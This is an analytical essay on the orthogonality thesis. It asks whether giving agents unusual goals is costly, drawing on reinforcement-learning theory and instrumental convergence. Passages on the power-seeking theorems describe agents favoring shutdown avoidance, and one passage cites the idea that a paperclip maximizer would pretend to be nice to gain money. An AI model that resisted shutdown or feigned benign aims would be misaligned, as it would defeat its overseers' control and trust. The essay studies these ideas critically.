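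Taylor is probably right about many architectures. But she treats an agent's reward function as its goal, and the two can differ. A developer could train a Minecraft agent with shaped rewards until it wins occasionally and then reward it only for winning. Winning might then be the finished agent's only goal. More importantly, developers choose the architecture, so one that copes badly with a goal makes that goal harder to build into an agent only if the alternatives cope badly too.

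### What training can reach

Entanglement most weakens claims about what realistic training would produce. *The orthogonality question is an engineering question*, a short forum post, recommends discussing the thesis in those terms. It asks whether anybody could realistically create a general intelligence with a specific goal, whereas most people assume that a general intelligence exists and ask what goals it would have. Its answer so far is no for narrow goals, because protein-folding models only fold proteins and chess engines only play chess. It allows that a narrow goal might produce general intelligence with "truly gargantuan amounts of compute", but considers this impractical.

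I don't think these examples show much about goals, because the systems have narrow worlds as well as narrow goals. A chess engine that understood economics would not win more games. A better test would be an agent with a narrow goal in a broad world, such as one that must maximize a single factory's output and can use anything in the real economy to do it. The goal also doesn't have to provide all the training. Language prediction generalized further than most other training objectives, as the post says, and developers can train a model on text first and give it a narrower goal afterwards.

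Training could fail to reach many goals without leading to any particular one. Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for the superintelligent AIs that people might build. Under what he calls incompleteness, no such AI could have goals from certain large categories. Under convergence, all such AIs would have one of a small set of goals. His arguments are mainly against convergence, and he admits that they work less well against incompleteness. Entanglement supports incompleteness at most. If an agent's skills are tied to the goal it learned them under, then agents that learn under different goals will end up with different skills and different goals, and nothing so far suggests that they would converge.

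Which goals are easy to give an AI would then depend on its training. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggested that chat systems are easy to align with banter and hard to align with power-seeking, while the reverse is true of game-playing agents. The easier goals also needn't be good ones. According to Yudkowsky, Christiano thought there was a significant probability that only some tractable goals can remain stable in powerful AIs with limited computation, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them. This could happen, for example, if an AI that retrains itself can reliably check only goals about its own sensory data. That would be a real restriction, making it harder to build an AI that cares about anything outside its own inputs.

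### When a cost becomes a restriction

None of these authors states the dispute as a formula, but a little notation makes it easier to see what they disagree about. Let C(g, k) be the least cost of producing an agent with final goal g at capability k, using whichever design and training method is cheapest. If somebody has a budget B, the goals within their reach at that capability are the ones that satisfy

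C(g, k) ≤ B

This is a building cost. It says nothing about how hard it would be to give the agent a different goal later.

The weak form requires only that C(g, k) be finite for every tractable goal. On the cost reading, C(g, k) is merely larger for some goals than for others. On the restriction reading, it is so large for many goals that they are out of reach in practice. The two readings disagree about how large C(g, k) is and how it grows as agents become more capable.

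The simplest possibility is that an unusual goal requires the same amount of extra resources at every level of capability. For example, an agent might need to store a careful definition of "paperclip", and that definition might not need to get longer as the agent gets better at making paperclips.

An unusual goal might also multiply the training needed by a constant factor. For example, a program might need ten times as many practice games to reach any given standard at the king race as at chess.

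In the worst case, the multiple grows with capability. Suppose at each step the agent with the usual goal finds a new shortcut that halves its work, and the agent with the unusual goal finds no equivalent. The multiple then doubles at every step. Xu's multiplicative speed-ups would have this effect if only one of the goals had good heuristics.

Suppose the cheapest agent costs 1 unit at the start, and its cost grows tenfold with each step of capability. The table shows how many times as much an agent with the unusual goal costs as the cheapest agent at the same step.

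| Step | Fixed surcharge of 1,000 units | Constant tenfold multiple | Multiple that doubles each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,001 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.001 | 10 | 64 |
| 7 | 1.0001 | 10 | 128 |
| 10 | about 1 | 10 | 1,024 |

Suppose a developer has a budget of 100 times the cheapest agent's cost. With the fixed surcharge, the developer can't afford the unusual goal at the start but can easily afford it by step 2, and by step 6 the surcharge is negligible. A constant tenfold multiple is affordable throughout. A constant thousandfold multiple isn't, unless the developer's budget grows tenfold while the cheapest agent's cost stays the same. The doubling multiple is affordable through step 6 but not from step 7 on.

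A hundredfold margin is generous. A developer who spends everything on the most capable agent they can build has no margin, so even a doubling of the cost rules out giving an agent that capable the unusual goal. They could still build a less capable agent with that goal. If each step in capability costs ten times as much as the last, and the unusual goal always multiplies the cost by ten, the agent with that goal will always be exactly one step behind the most capable agent the developer could otherwise build.

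When the multiple keeps doubling, the agent falls further and further behind. Each step costs 20 times as much as the last, so the money that would take the cheapest agent to step 10 takes this one between seven and eight steps, and the money for step 20 takes it a little over 15. But it keeps improving, and even this kind of cost sets no ceiling on how capable an agent with an unusual goal can be unless budgets stop growing.

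The bird-and-worm experiments are weak evidence about which pattern to expect. At some planning depths, the best substitute reward did at least as well as the designer's own goal did with two more steps of look-ahead. The bird had five actions to choose from at each step, so those two steps would take 25 times as much work if it searched every branch separately. That large multiple disappeared once the bird could plan far enough ahead, instead of growing with its capability. The environment had only nine squares, so one would want to see the same result in a more complicated one before relying on it.

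Armstrong's two-part machine puts an upper limit on C(g, k). Anyone who can build a capable mind with a convenient goal can get an agent that pursues any goal they can measure, by adding a component that rewards the mind for advancing that goal and letting the mind learn how. The extra cost is the reward component plus the learning. The reward component might add a roughly fixed amount, as long as the mind can't fool it. The learning might add very little or a prohibitive amount, depending on whether the goal has good heuristics to find, but an agent that valued the goal for its own sake would have to learn just as much.

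A cost amounts to a restriction, then, when it exceeds every budget that anyone will have for an agent of the relevant capability within the period in question. Suppose an agent with an unusual goal always costs a thousand times as much as the cheapest agent of the same capability, and developers can afford only a hundred times as much. That goal may as well be impossible for the next three years, unless budgets grow tenfold relative to the cost of the cheapest agent by then. Over fifty years, the cost may only delay such an agent. The cost makes no difference to which minds are possible at all, which is what Bostrom and Yudkowsky were asking.

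## How much more must an agent learn to be ready for any goal?

Reinforcement learning theorists have proved bounds on how much experience one agent needs before it can act well on many goals.

Imagine a courier drone in a windy town with S rooftops (states). From each roof, it can set off in A directions (actions). The wind may carry it to the roof it aimed for or to a different one, with probabilities the drone has to learn. Each trip (episode) lasts H hops (the horizon). A reward function specifies the goal by giving each combination of roof and direction a score between 0 and 1, so a trip scores at most H. A policy is near-optimal if its average score per trip is within ε of the best possible. How many trips must the drone make before it can reliably produce such a policy? Suppose S = 10,000, A = 4 and H = 50.

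### One reward and every reward

If the drone knows its reward function from the start, it needs at least on the order of H²SA/ε² episodes in the worst case, as Dann and Brunskill (2015) proved in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. Their own algorithm needed S times as many, but later algorithms achieved the minimum. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that the minimum rises to H³SA/ε² if the wind can also differ from one hop to the next, and an existing algorithm achieves it. In both cases, a town with twice as many roofs takes about twice as many trips.

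Now suppose the drone must explore without any reward and is given a reward function only afterwards, possibly one chosen to make it fail. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) devised a method for this in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*. For each roof and each hop, the drone creates a temporary reward for being on that roof at that hop, and practises getting there. It then flies many trips using a random mixture of the policies it has learned, and counts where each direction takes it from each roof to build a table of the wind. It can use this table to plan for any later reward function without more practice trips. Roofs it can hardly ever reach don't matter, because they contribute almost nothing to any policy's score.

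The method needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, and Jin and colleagues proved that no method can do better than H²S²A/ε². These bounds differ by a factor of H³, which is 125,000 for the drone. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) showed that the minimum is H³S²A/ε² in worlds whose transitions can change from step to step, which a 2021 algorithm had already achieved. The minimum for learning one reward has the same horizon term, so preparing for every reward takes S times as many episodes, or 10,000 times as many trips for the drone.

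This factor describes how the learning requirements grow. It isn't a measured ratio, because the bounds leave out constants and logarithmic terms that could change the ratio considerably.

The extra S comes from how much the drone has to know about each direction. If its only goal is to reach the hospital, it needs one number for each direction from each roof, namely how good its prospects are, on average, after setting off that way. To be ready for every goal, it needs the probability of landing on each of the 10,000 roofs, since a later goal could make any of them important. (The ambulance driver's tables of numbers grew by the same factor when she wanted to be ready for every destination.)

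The worst case is quite contrived. Jin and colleagues imagine a world in which the agent can steer perfectly to any of a large number of places, each of which then scatters it over the same set of end points with almost equal probabilities. Whoever chooses the scores for the end points can make any tiny difference in those probabilities matter. The proof also requires the agent to be ready for a number of reward functions that is exponential in the number of states, S. For 10,000 states, that number has more than 4,000 digits. The worst case also depends on chance, because if there were no wind and each direction always led to the same roof, the drone could try every direction from every roof once and be ready for all goals.

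### A thousand goals

It is more realistic to ask that an agent be ready for a list of N goals, which it doesn't see until it has finished exploring, than for every possible scoring of 10,000 rooftops. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) studied this in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* with an algorithm called UCBZERO. The drone keeps a bonus for each direction from each roof, which shrinks as it tries that direction more often. It plans its trips to collect as much bonus as possible, so it keeps going back to whatever it knows least about. When the goals arrive, the drone gets sample scores for the trips it has already made and works out a policy for each goal from the same records.

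| The agent must be ready for | Episodes that are enough | Episodes that any method needs |
|---|---|---|
| One known reward | H³SA/ε² | H³SA/ε² |
| N fixed rewards, known only from samples | H⁵SA(log N + ι)/ε² | H²SA log N/ε² |
| Every reward | H³S²A/ε² | H³S²A/ε² |

All the entries omit constants, and the first and last rows also omit logarithmic terms. The symbol ι stands for a logarithmic term that applies to an agent with a single goal too.

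Adding goals requires little extra data because the drone can use the same trips for all of them. The only added risk is that the records are misleading for one of the N goals, and the chance of that falls exponentially as the drone collects more data. Making that chance N times smaller therefore takes extra data that grows only with log N.

The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the lower bounds suggest that being ready for 1,000 goals takes roughly 7 times as many trips as learning one. UCBZERO's guarantee suggests a much smaller increase, because log N is added to ι. For the drone, with a 5% risk of failure and trillions of trips, ι is between 45 and 50, so preparing for 1,000 goals would add about 15% to the trips the same algorithm needs for one. Training separately for each goal would take 1,000 times as many trips as training for one.

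These comparisons leave out the horizon, H. UCBZERO's guarantee grows with H⁵ and those of the best single-goal methods with H³, which for 50 hops adds another factor of 2,500. Li, Yan and colleagues removed this factor in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They showed that preparing for many fixed rewards takes the same order of trips as learning one, provided the number of rewards is at most some power of S, A and H. But other terms in their formula are negligible only when ε is tiny, about 10⁻¹⁹ for the drone, whose trips can score up to 50. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm raises this threshold to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. At any accuracy a courier company would care about, the other terms still dominate. So there is good evidence that the number of trips needed for a fixed list of goals need not grow with S², but the number itself is much less certain.

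How much an agent must learn also depends on whether it is told its goals or has to infer them from samples. If it gets the exact reward function, the S² bound limits the total exploration needed, however many goals there are. If it gets only noisy samples of the rewards, then with enough goals, the samples will be misleading for some of them by chance. Zhang and colleagues' lower bound therefore keeps rising with N, and no finite amount of exploration is enough for an unlimited number of goals.

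This excludes the computing time the drone still needs to turn a table of the wind into a policy for each new goal.

### Why the bounds give no surcharge for an unusual goal

The bound for a single reward depends on S, A, H and ε, but not on the content of the goal. The algorithms that achieve it give the same guarantee whether the drone's goal is to reach the hospital or to visit as many bakeries as possible before noon. The hard case doesn't depend on a strange goal either. Domingues and colleagues build a world with one good state, which gives a reward, and one bad state, which doesn't. The agent chooses when to set off and which branches of a tree to follow, and only one action, at one place and time, slightly improves its chance of reaching the good state. Finding that action is slow because the agent has so many combinations of place, time and action to try.

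Individual goals can still differ greatly in difficulty, since the theorems guarantee only an upper bound. A goal that every policy achieves takes no learning. But the theorems give no reason to expect that goals people find odd will be closer to the bound than ordinary ones. If unusual goals are in fact harder to build into an agent, something outside the theorems must explain why.

Prior knowledge is one plausible explanation. The drone starts with a blank table, whereas a developer may start with a model that already knows a lot about hospitals and nothing about the alternative. Sparse feedback is another, though it depends on how the agent explores. Jin and colleagues note that an agent moving at random can take exponential time to reach a distant corner where the reward is, while algorithms that seek out unfamiliar states avoid this. Taylor's Minecraft agent, which almost never wins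 by accident, therefore illustrates a weakness in a common way of exploring, and better exploration might reduce it. (In a world as large as Minecraft's, visiting every state isn't an option, so the theorems don't show how much.)

The most important omission from these results is heuristics. The results concern "tabular" agents, which learn about every state separately and can't use what they find in one state to guess about another. That can't work in chess, where no program will ever visit more than a tiny fraction of the positions. A capable agent has to generalize, and if its generalizations are useful for some goals and not others, the amount it must learn can differ between goals in ways that a theorem about tabular agents can't capture.

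When an agent can generalize, being ready for every reward may take no more learning than being ready for one. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) considers worlds where the transitions and rewards are both linear in a known list of d features of each state and action. In the worst case, a learner with one known reward needs at least d²H²/ε² episodes, while d²H⁵/ε² are enough for every reward. These bounds differ only in the power of the horizon H, and neither depends on S. If 20 features were enough to describe the drone's town, d² would be 400, however many roofs there were. But "every reward" here means every weighted sum of those features, so a goal that depends on something the features leave out isn't covered.

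### One trained model for many rewards

Engineers can use the same idea to build agents that switch goals without planning from scratch. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) presents a method that starts by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ lists the features of a step from s to s′, and the weights w express the goal. For the ambulance driver, the features might be minutes spent, hills climbed and bakeries passed. For each road out of each junction, she records how much of each feature she would accumulate if she took that road and then drove in her usual way. These totals are the successor features, ψ. The value of taking the road is then

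Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

If she starts to care about bakeries, she only has to change w and redo the multiplication. ψ keeps the roads separate from the goal, whereas the "six minutes" written at a junction combined them irreversibly.

But it does so only for one way of driving. If her usual way always ends at the hospital, ψ gives the number of bakeries on the way there, and the best route for bakeries may be elsewhere. The agent can instead keep successor features for several policies and, at each junction, take the road that looks best under any of them. The resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one, but it needn't be optimal. The same work proves that an agent will do well on a new task if it has already seen a similar one. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), extends the guarantees to rewards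 that aren't exact weighted sums of the features. An unusual goal puts this kind of agent at a disadvantage in a fairly precise sense, because its guarantee weakens as the new goal becomes less like the old ones.

In forward-backward representations, the agent learns its own features. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, train two functions on experience without rewards. The forward function F describes where the agent will spend its time if it takes a certain action and then follows a certain policy. The backward function B describes the ways of reaching a state. Training adjusts them until multiplying F for one situation by B for another gives roughly how much time the agent will spend in the second after starting from the first, relative to how common the second is in the training data. Each policy has a label z, which is a list of d numbers.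 When a reward function arrives, the agent finds the right label by averaging over its stored experience, and then acts:

z = average of r(s, a) · B(s, a)

chosen action in s = the a that maximizes F(s, a, z) · z

There is no planning step. If training were perfect, the resulting policy would be optimal for any reward. Otherwise, it falls short in proportion to the error in the product of F and B. For rewards no greater than 1, the shortfall is 3/(1 − γ) times that error, where γ is the discount applied to each further step into the future. With γ at 0.98, which corresponds to looking roughly 50 steps ahead, the shortfall is 150 times the error.

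The main loss of accuracy comes from compressing each goal into d numbers. In Touati and Ollivier's experiments, about 100 numbers were enough for navigation, though the agents blurred nearby rewards together while getting long-range behaviour right. A drone like this might find the right district but land on the wrong roof. More seriously, the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero, so it would act as though it had no goal. Developers can increase d, add the relevant variables to B or fine-tune the agent once they know the reward, but all of these require extra resources. They can also save resources by preparing for fewer goals. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, Touati and Ollivier trained B only on the player's position, which prepares the agent for any goal about that position.

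*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs d to be at least the number of states times the number of actions, which is 40,000 for the drone and infinite for a robot whose position varies continuously. With any smaller d, the predicted values for some rewards can be arbitrarily far off. Training can also fail to converge, because F and B depend on the policies while the policies depend on F. The paper's simpler version learns the representations for one fixed policy and improves that policy once for each new reward. Across ten control benchmarks, it raised average performance on new rewards by 24% without further training. But a single improvement to a fixed policy generally won't make it optimal, so the simpler version is more reliable partly because it attempts less.

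### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

These methods are compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, which averages over every possible problem and gives each the same weight. Suppose the drone must predict which of eight roofs it has never seen are safe to land on. There are 256 possible answers, and every method of prediction gets exactly four roofs right when averaged over all of them. A method that has learned from other roofs that flat ones are usually safe does no better than a coin flip, because for every possible town where the pattern continues there is another where it reverses.

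Almost none of the problems in this average have any pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes this point using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string of data. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Real data is very different. The paper argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, which neural networks are well suited to finding. It also cites theoretical results showing that a general preference for simple answers is enough for learning from simple data.

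An agent with many goals in one world faces an even narrower set of problems, because the wind is the same whether the drone is looking for hospitals or bakeries. In a town too large to explore, the drone has to guess about roofs it hasn't visited, but the regularities that make its guesses good don't depend on its goal.

The theorem still partly applies to a goal with no pattern, like the scrambled chess score. If somebody assigned each roof a random score, knowing 9,000 of the scores wouldn't help the drone predict the other 1,000. The goal of maximizing paperclips does have a pattern, because anyone who knows what a paperclip is can recognize one they have never seen before.

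## How much of what an agent learns would serve almost any goal?

The courier drone's knowledge of the wind is goal-general competence, knowledge and skill that would help with almost any goal in the same world. A list of the quickest hops to the hospital is goal-specific competence, which helps with only one goal or a narrow range of goals. If most of an agent's competence is goal-general, entanglement affects only the rest, and an agent with an unusual goal should do nearly as well as any other.

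### Means that many goals share

One reason to expect a lot of overlap is instrumental convergence, the claim that the same intermediate aims are useful for many different final goals. Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these aims because they help across a wide range of goals and situations. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

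Yudkowsky relies on the same idea in his reply about curiosity, where he says that a paperclip maximizer does science because science helps it make paperclips. He also points out that an agent can settle questions of fact without settling what it ought to do. Whether it's sunny outside is the same question for somebody who wants a tan and somebody who wants to dry paint. This is convincing for general methods like measurement and statistics, but less so for the facts a limited agent has already learned, because its goal influenced which facts were worth learning.

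Bostrom's thesis also treats two claims as one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) separates the claim that certain things would help agents achieve their goals from the claim that agents will pursue those things. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. Gallow makes the same distinction in *Instrumental Divergence*, where he says a billion dollars would be useful to him but not worth the time it would take to earn.

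Whether chemistry would help an agent with a new goal depends on the first claim. But the agent will have chemistry to carry over only if it already found chemistry worth learning, and that depends on the second claim.

Gallow adds that too many things are useful if an agent gives up nothing to get them, including birthday candles as well as power. An agent with limited memory and training time has to give something up to learn a skill, so it matters how much each skill helps. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If any increase in the chance of success counts, then a skill that raises the chance from one in a billion to two in a billion promotes the goal, even though the agent will still almost certainly fail.

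### The theorem about power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a formal version of part of the thesis. In their main example, an agent makes one irreversible choice between shutting down, entering the room on the left, and entering the room on the right. The right-hand room has two places where the agent can stay forever, and the left-hand room has one.

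They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions R of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the value of situation s to an agent that acts perfectly for reward function R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current situation, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as the discount γ approaches 1. If each place gets a random score between 0 and 1, a shut-down agent has a power of 1/2, the average of one random score. The right-hand room has two places to stay, and an agent at either one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random scores.

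The proof starts with any reward function that makes shutting down the best choice in the long run, and swaps the score for being shut down with the score of a place in the right-hand room. Under the new scores, the best choice is to go right and stay there. Every reward function that favors shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favors staying on, so at least half of the ways to rearrange any set of scores favor avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises this share to at least three-quarters, because the agent can stay forever in four places, only one of which is shutdown, and a random rearrangement is equally likely to give any of the four the highest score among them.

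The theorem assumes a finite world and an agent that sees its whole situation and always chooses perfectly. It also requires a symmetry where the region with more options contains a copy of the smaller one. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely, but they acknowledge that even superhuman trained policies are rarely optimal and that designers don't pick reward functions at random.

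For this question, the most important assumption is that agents choose perfectly. The theorem's agents never have to learn or save computation, so the theorem can show that many goals favor the same first step, but not that the same shortcuts help afterwards. The definition of power is limited in the same way. It counts every goal that a perfect agent could achieve from the agent's current state, but a chess network that can only play for checkmate gains nothing from options that suit other goals.

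Thorstad objects to the counting itself. Suppose a modeller replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. One could reply that a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same. But then the number of states in any region, not just Dreamland, is not a good guide to how agents would value it.

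### Random desires

Gallow approaches the problem with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and, for each complete way the world could be, randomly picks a score for how much Sia wants it, independently of the other scores. In any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either.

With three or more options, a bias appears. An act with a certain outcome gets the score of a single world, which may be very high or very low. An act that could lead to many worlds gets an average of their scores, which is usually middling and so less often the best. Sia is therefore somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the probabilities are about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also finds a bias towards keeping her present desires and another towards having more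 choices later. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.)

He finds no bias towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources. If anything, Sia would leave more to chance by making herself smarter, since she can't know what she would choose afterwards.

This is a good objection to anyone who expects convergence while knowing nothing about an agent's goals. But Sia's desires are much stranger than a paperclip maximizer's. Knowing her score for one world doesn't help predict her score for another that differs by a single grain of sand. A paperclip maximizer's score rises with one quantity, and more steel usually means more paperclips. The case for shared means is strongest for goals like that, where the agent wants as much as possible of something physical. It is weaker for modest goals.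 Gallow's example is an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to invent things would only make it late.

### A heuristic for any destination

Even agents that share aims need shortcuts to achieve them. Wentworth argues that these shortcuts tend to depend on the environment and not much on the goal.

His main example is finding a way through a maze. A* (pronounced "A star") is a standard search method that gives each place x a score:

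f(x) = g(x) + h(x)

Here g(x) is the distance travelled to reach x, and h(x) is an estimate of the distance still to go. The search always continues from the place where g(x) + h(x) is lowest. A good estimate saves a lot of work because the search can mostly ignore places that lead away from the exit.

One way to get such an estimate is to drop a constraint and solve the easier problem that remains, which computer scientists call relaxation. If a maze had no walls, the shortest route to the exit would be a straight line. From a spot 3 metres east and 4 metres north of the exit, the estimate h is therefore 5 metres. If the exit moves, the same formula gives the new distance, and the searcher doesn't have to learn anything.

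Wentworth finds the same pattern in ordinary life. Somebody with little free time can plan a trip to the shops by first finding a gap in the calendar and settling everything else later. That also works for meetings, workouts and holidays, though it would be less useful to somebody with nothing else to do. He gives two reasons to expect heuristics like this. First, the same physical laws, human laws, and limits on time and money constrain nearly every plan a person makes. Second, distant parts of the world affect one another mostly through a few summary quantities, while noise wipes out the rest of the information, so controlling those quantities is useful whatever one's goal.

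The maze example also shows that a general heuristic saves less work than one made for a single destination. The ambulance driver's table of minutes to the hospital is useful only for reaching the hospital, but its estimates are perfect because they take every street and river into account. Suppose her best route passes 100 of the town's 10,000 junctions. A search with no estimate might examine nearly all 10,000, while a search with the table needs to examine little besides the route itself. A search using straight-line distance falls somewhere in between. It works well where the streets form a regular grid, and badly where a river separates her from the hospital and the only bridge is miles away.

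Using straight-line distance also assumes that the goal is to reach a particular place. If the driver wants to pass as many bakeries as possible before noon, she can still drop a constraint by imagining that she can fly between them, but the best route would still be hard to find. She would have to simplify further, perhaps by counting the bakeries close enough to reach by noon, which would give a cruder estimate. Relaxation is a general method for making heuristics, but it makes better ones for some goals than for others.

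### One goal in training

Shah doubted that training would produce general heuristics. He thought the heuristics in A* are already very specific to the setting and the goal, and would presumably have to become more specific for the search to become more powerful. He asked Wentworth why training a search system with a single objective wouldn't build in many heuristics specific to that objective, since training only ever rewards success at it.

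Wentworth answered that even a search with one final goal has to solve many smaller problems. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it helps to work out how to get to Sacramento, and the same search can do that if it accepts different destinations. A system with one final goal therefore benefits from a search that can take many goals. Wentworth also expects training to favor compact solutions. If a policy depends on fewer of a network's weights, the others can take almost any value, so more settings of the weights produce that policy and training is more likely to find one. A single search that works for every subproblem is more compact than a separate mechanism for each.

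Shah found this plausible and said he hadn't been thinking about the recursive part when he raised his objection. He still expected real systems to be closely tuned to the domains they were trained on, with search playing a smaller role.

How widely Wentworth's answer applies depends on how varied an agent's subproblems are. Stockfish solves a huge number, but they all contribute to checkmate, and almost none reward White for hoarding pawns. An agent running a factory in the real economy would need to buy materials, persuade officials, repair machines and forecast prices, and those skills would be useful for many other goals.

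An agent with a general search can also use specialized shortcuts. If the same subproblem comes up a million times, the agent benefits from storing the answer, and its final goal influences which subproblems come up that often. Wentworth accepts that agents will store answers, but expects instrumental convergence to make the same subproblems common under many goals. His answer to Shah therefore depends on how much convergence there is, which nobody can work out from the design of the search alone.

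### What an agent with many goals must know

*General agents contain world models*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives firmer support for shared knowledge. It proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This model approximates the probability that each action leads from one state to another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that people also use "world model" for many other things, including video generators and learned simulators.

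The theorem requires an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, at least two actions, fixed rules, and some way to get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as input and picks one action at each step, without randomizing. Its goals are sequences of subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The theorem makes no assumption about the agent's design or training.

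The proof recovers the model by asking the agent to choose between bets. Suppose somebody wants to know how often the wind carries the courier drone to the hospital when it sets off north from the school. They give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn left first, and then land at the hospital at most k times in 100 departures north from the school
- turn right first, and then land there more than k times in 100 such departures

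The drone's first turn indicates which is more likely. It should turn right when k is very small and left when k is close to 100. If the true probability is 0.3, a perfect drone switches from right to left at k = 30. Repeating this for every roof, direction and landing place gives the whole table of wind probabilities.

An imperfect drone may switch a little too early or too late, but the error in an estimated probability p is at most

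√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each departure counts as two subgoals and the first turn as one more, so 100 departures make n = 201. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.05 of the truth. With 10,000 departures, it is within about 0.005.

The researchers also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not ensure that the procedure would be accurate. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

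*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize and to environments they can only partly observe. It also shows that the theorem holds when the agent is competent only at goals that offer a choice between two sequences, rather than at every goal of a given length.

Neither result covers an agent with one goal. Its choices show which actions best serve that goal, but *General agents contain world models* notes that recovering the full model requires the agent's policy for several goals. Those goals must also concern more than the next state, because an agent can be perfect at every goal that concerns only the next state without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities of different outcomes. So the theorem doesn't establish what a paperclip maximizer must know if it has only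 ever pursued paperclips. Wentworth's point about subproblems might help. If such an agent contains a part that reliably achieves a wide range of subgoals, the theorem applies to that part whatever the final goal is.

The model may also lack details needed for an unusual goal. Suppose the wind carries the drone to a certain roof once in 10,000 departures. With n = 201 and δ = 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.001, ten times that probability, so the drone could be competent at all its goals even if its model left this possibility out. A new goal with more subgoals might require that information. The theorem also doesn't require the model to include anything outside the drone's list of states. If that list includes only positions, the model may not show which roofs are red.

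More importantly, working out a good policy from an accurate model can take an enormous amount of computation, even though the model contains enough information to do so for any goal defined on its states. Stockfish has always had a perfect model of how the pieces move, but it would still need a new evaluation function to hoard pawns. The theorem gives good reason to think that a broadly competent agent has much of the knowledge a new goal would require, but it doesn't show how many of the agent's shortcuts would still work.

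### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose an agent's heuristics cut the time it needs to make a plan from 1,000 hours to one. Suppose also that heuristics useful for almost any goal make it 100 times faster, and heuristics specific to its current goal make it another ten times faster. If the agent gets an unusual goal and keeps only the general heuristics, the same amount of planning takes ten hours. That is ten times slower than before, but still 100 times faster than with no heuristics.

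The table varies these numbers.

| Total speed-up | Goal-general part | Slowdown from losing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10 |

Measured in powers of ten, general heuristics account for two-thirds of the speed-up in both the first row (two out of three) and the third (four out of six). Yet the slowdown is ten times as large in the third row. So the disadvantage of an unusual goal can grow as agents become more capable, even if most competence is goal-general at every level of ability. The disadvantage stays constant only if general heuristics account for all the further improvement, as in the last row.

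The actual loss could be smaller or larger than this multiplication suggests. An agent that learned its unusual goal from the start might find heuristics specific to that goal and lose nothing. The loss could exceed a factor of ten if an agent switched goals and kept using its old heuristics, because a misleading heuristic can be worse than none. None of these authors has measured the split between general and specific heuristics in any capable agent.

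### Shared aims, different methods

Two agents can want the same thing and need different skills to get it. A children's hospital and a paperclip maximizer both need money. The hospital can raise it by telling donors truthfully what it plans to do. The maximizer would have to earn it some other way or, as Yudkowsky suggests, temporarily pretend to be nice. Pretending takes extra work because the agent has to keep track of both what a nice agent would do and what it actually intends. Methods that depend on other people's trust may carry over from one goal to another less well than methods for handling steel.

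Scientific expertise also carries over unevenly from one goal to another. Someone who has spent ten years looking for cancer drugs knows how to design an experiment, judge a statistical result and abandon a bad idea. Those skills would help with research on wire, but most of the facts they learned about tumours wouldn't. Agents with different goals therefore share the aim of acquiring knowledge only if we don't specify which knowledge.

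The overlap may also be narrower than it looks because the familiar examples of different goals are nearly all human ones. Curing diseases, winning elections and selling shoes all involve dealing with people, using existing tools and moving things around at roughly human scale. A model trained on human writing learns methods for goals that people have had reason to pursue. Suppose an agent's only goal was to make the rock in the Earth's mantle flow in a spiral. Physics and money would help, but the agent's developer would have hardly any existing methods for steering the mantle to train it on.

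(People paid to do it would be equally lost, so by Yudkowsky's payment test this doesn't count against the strong form.)

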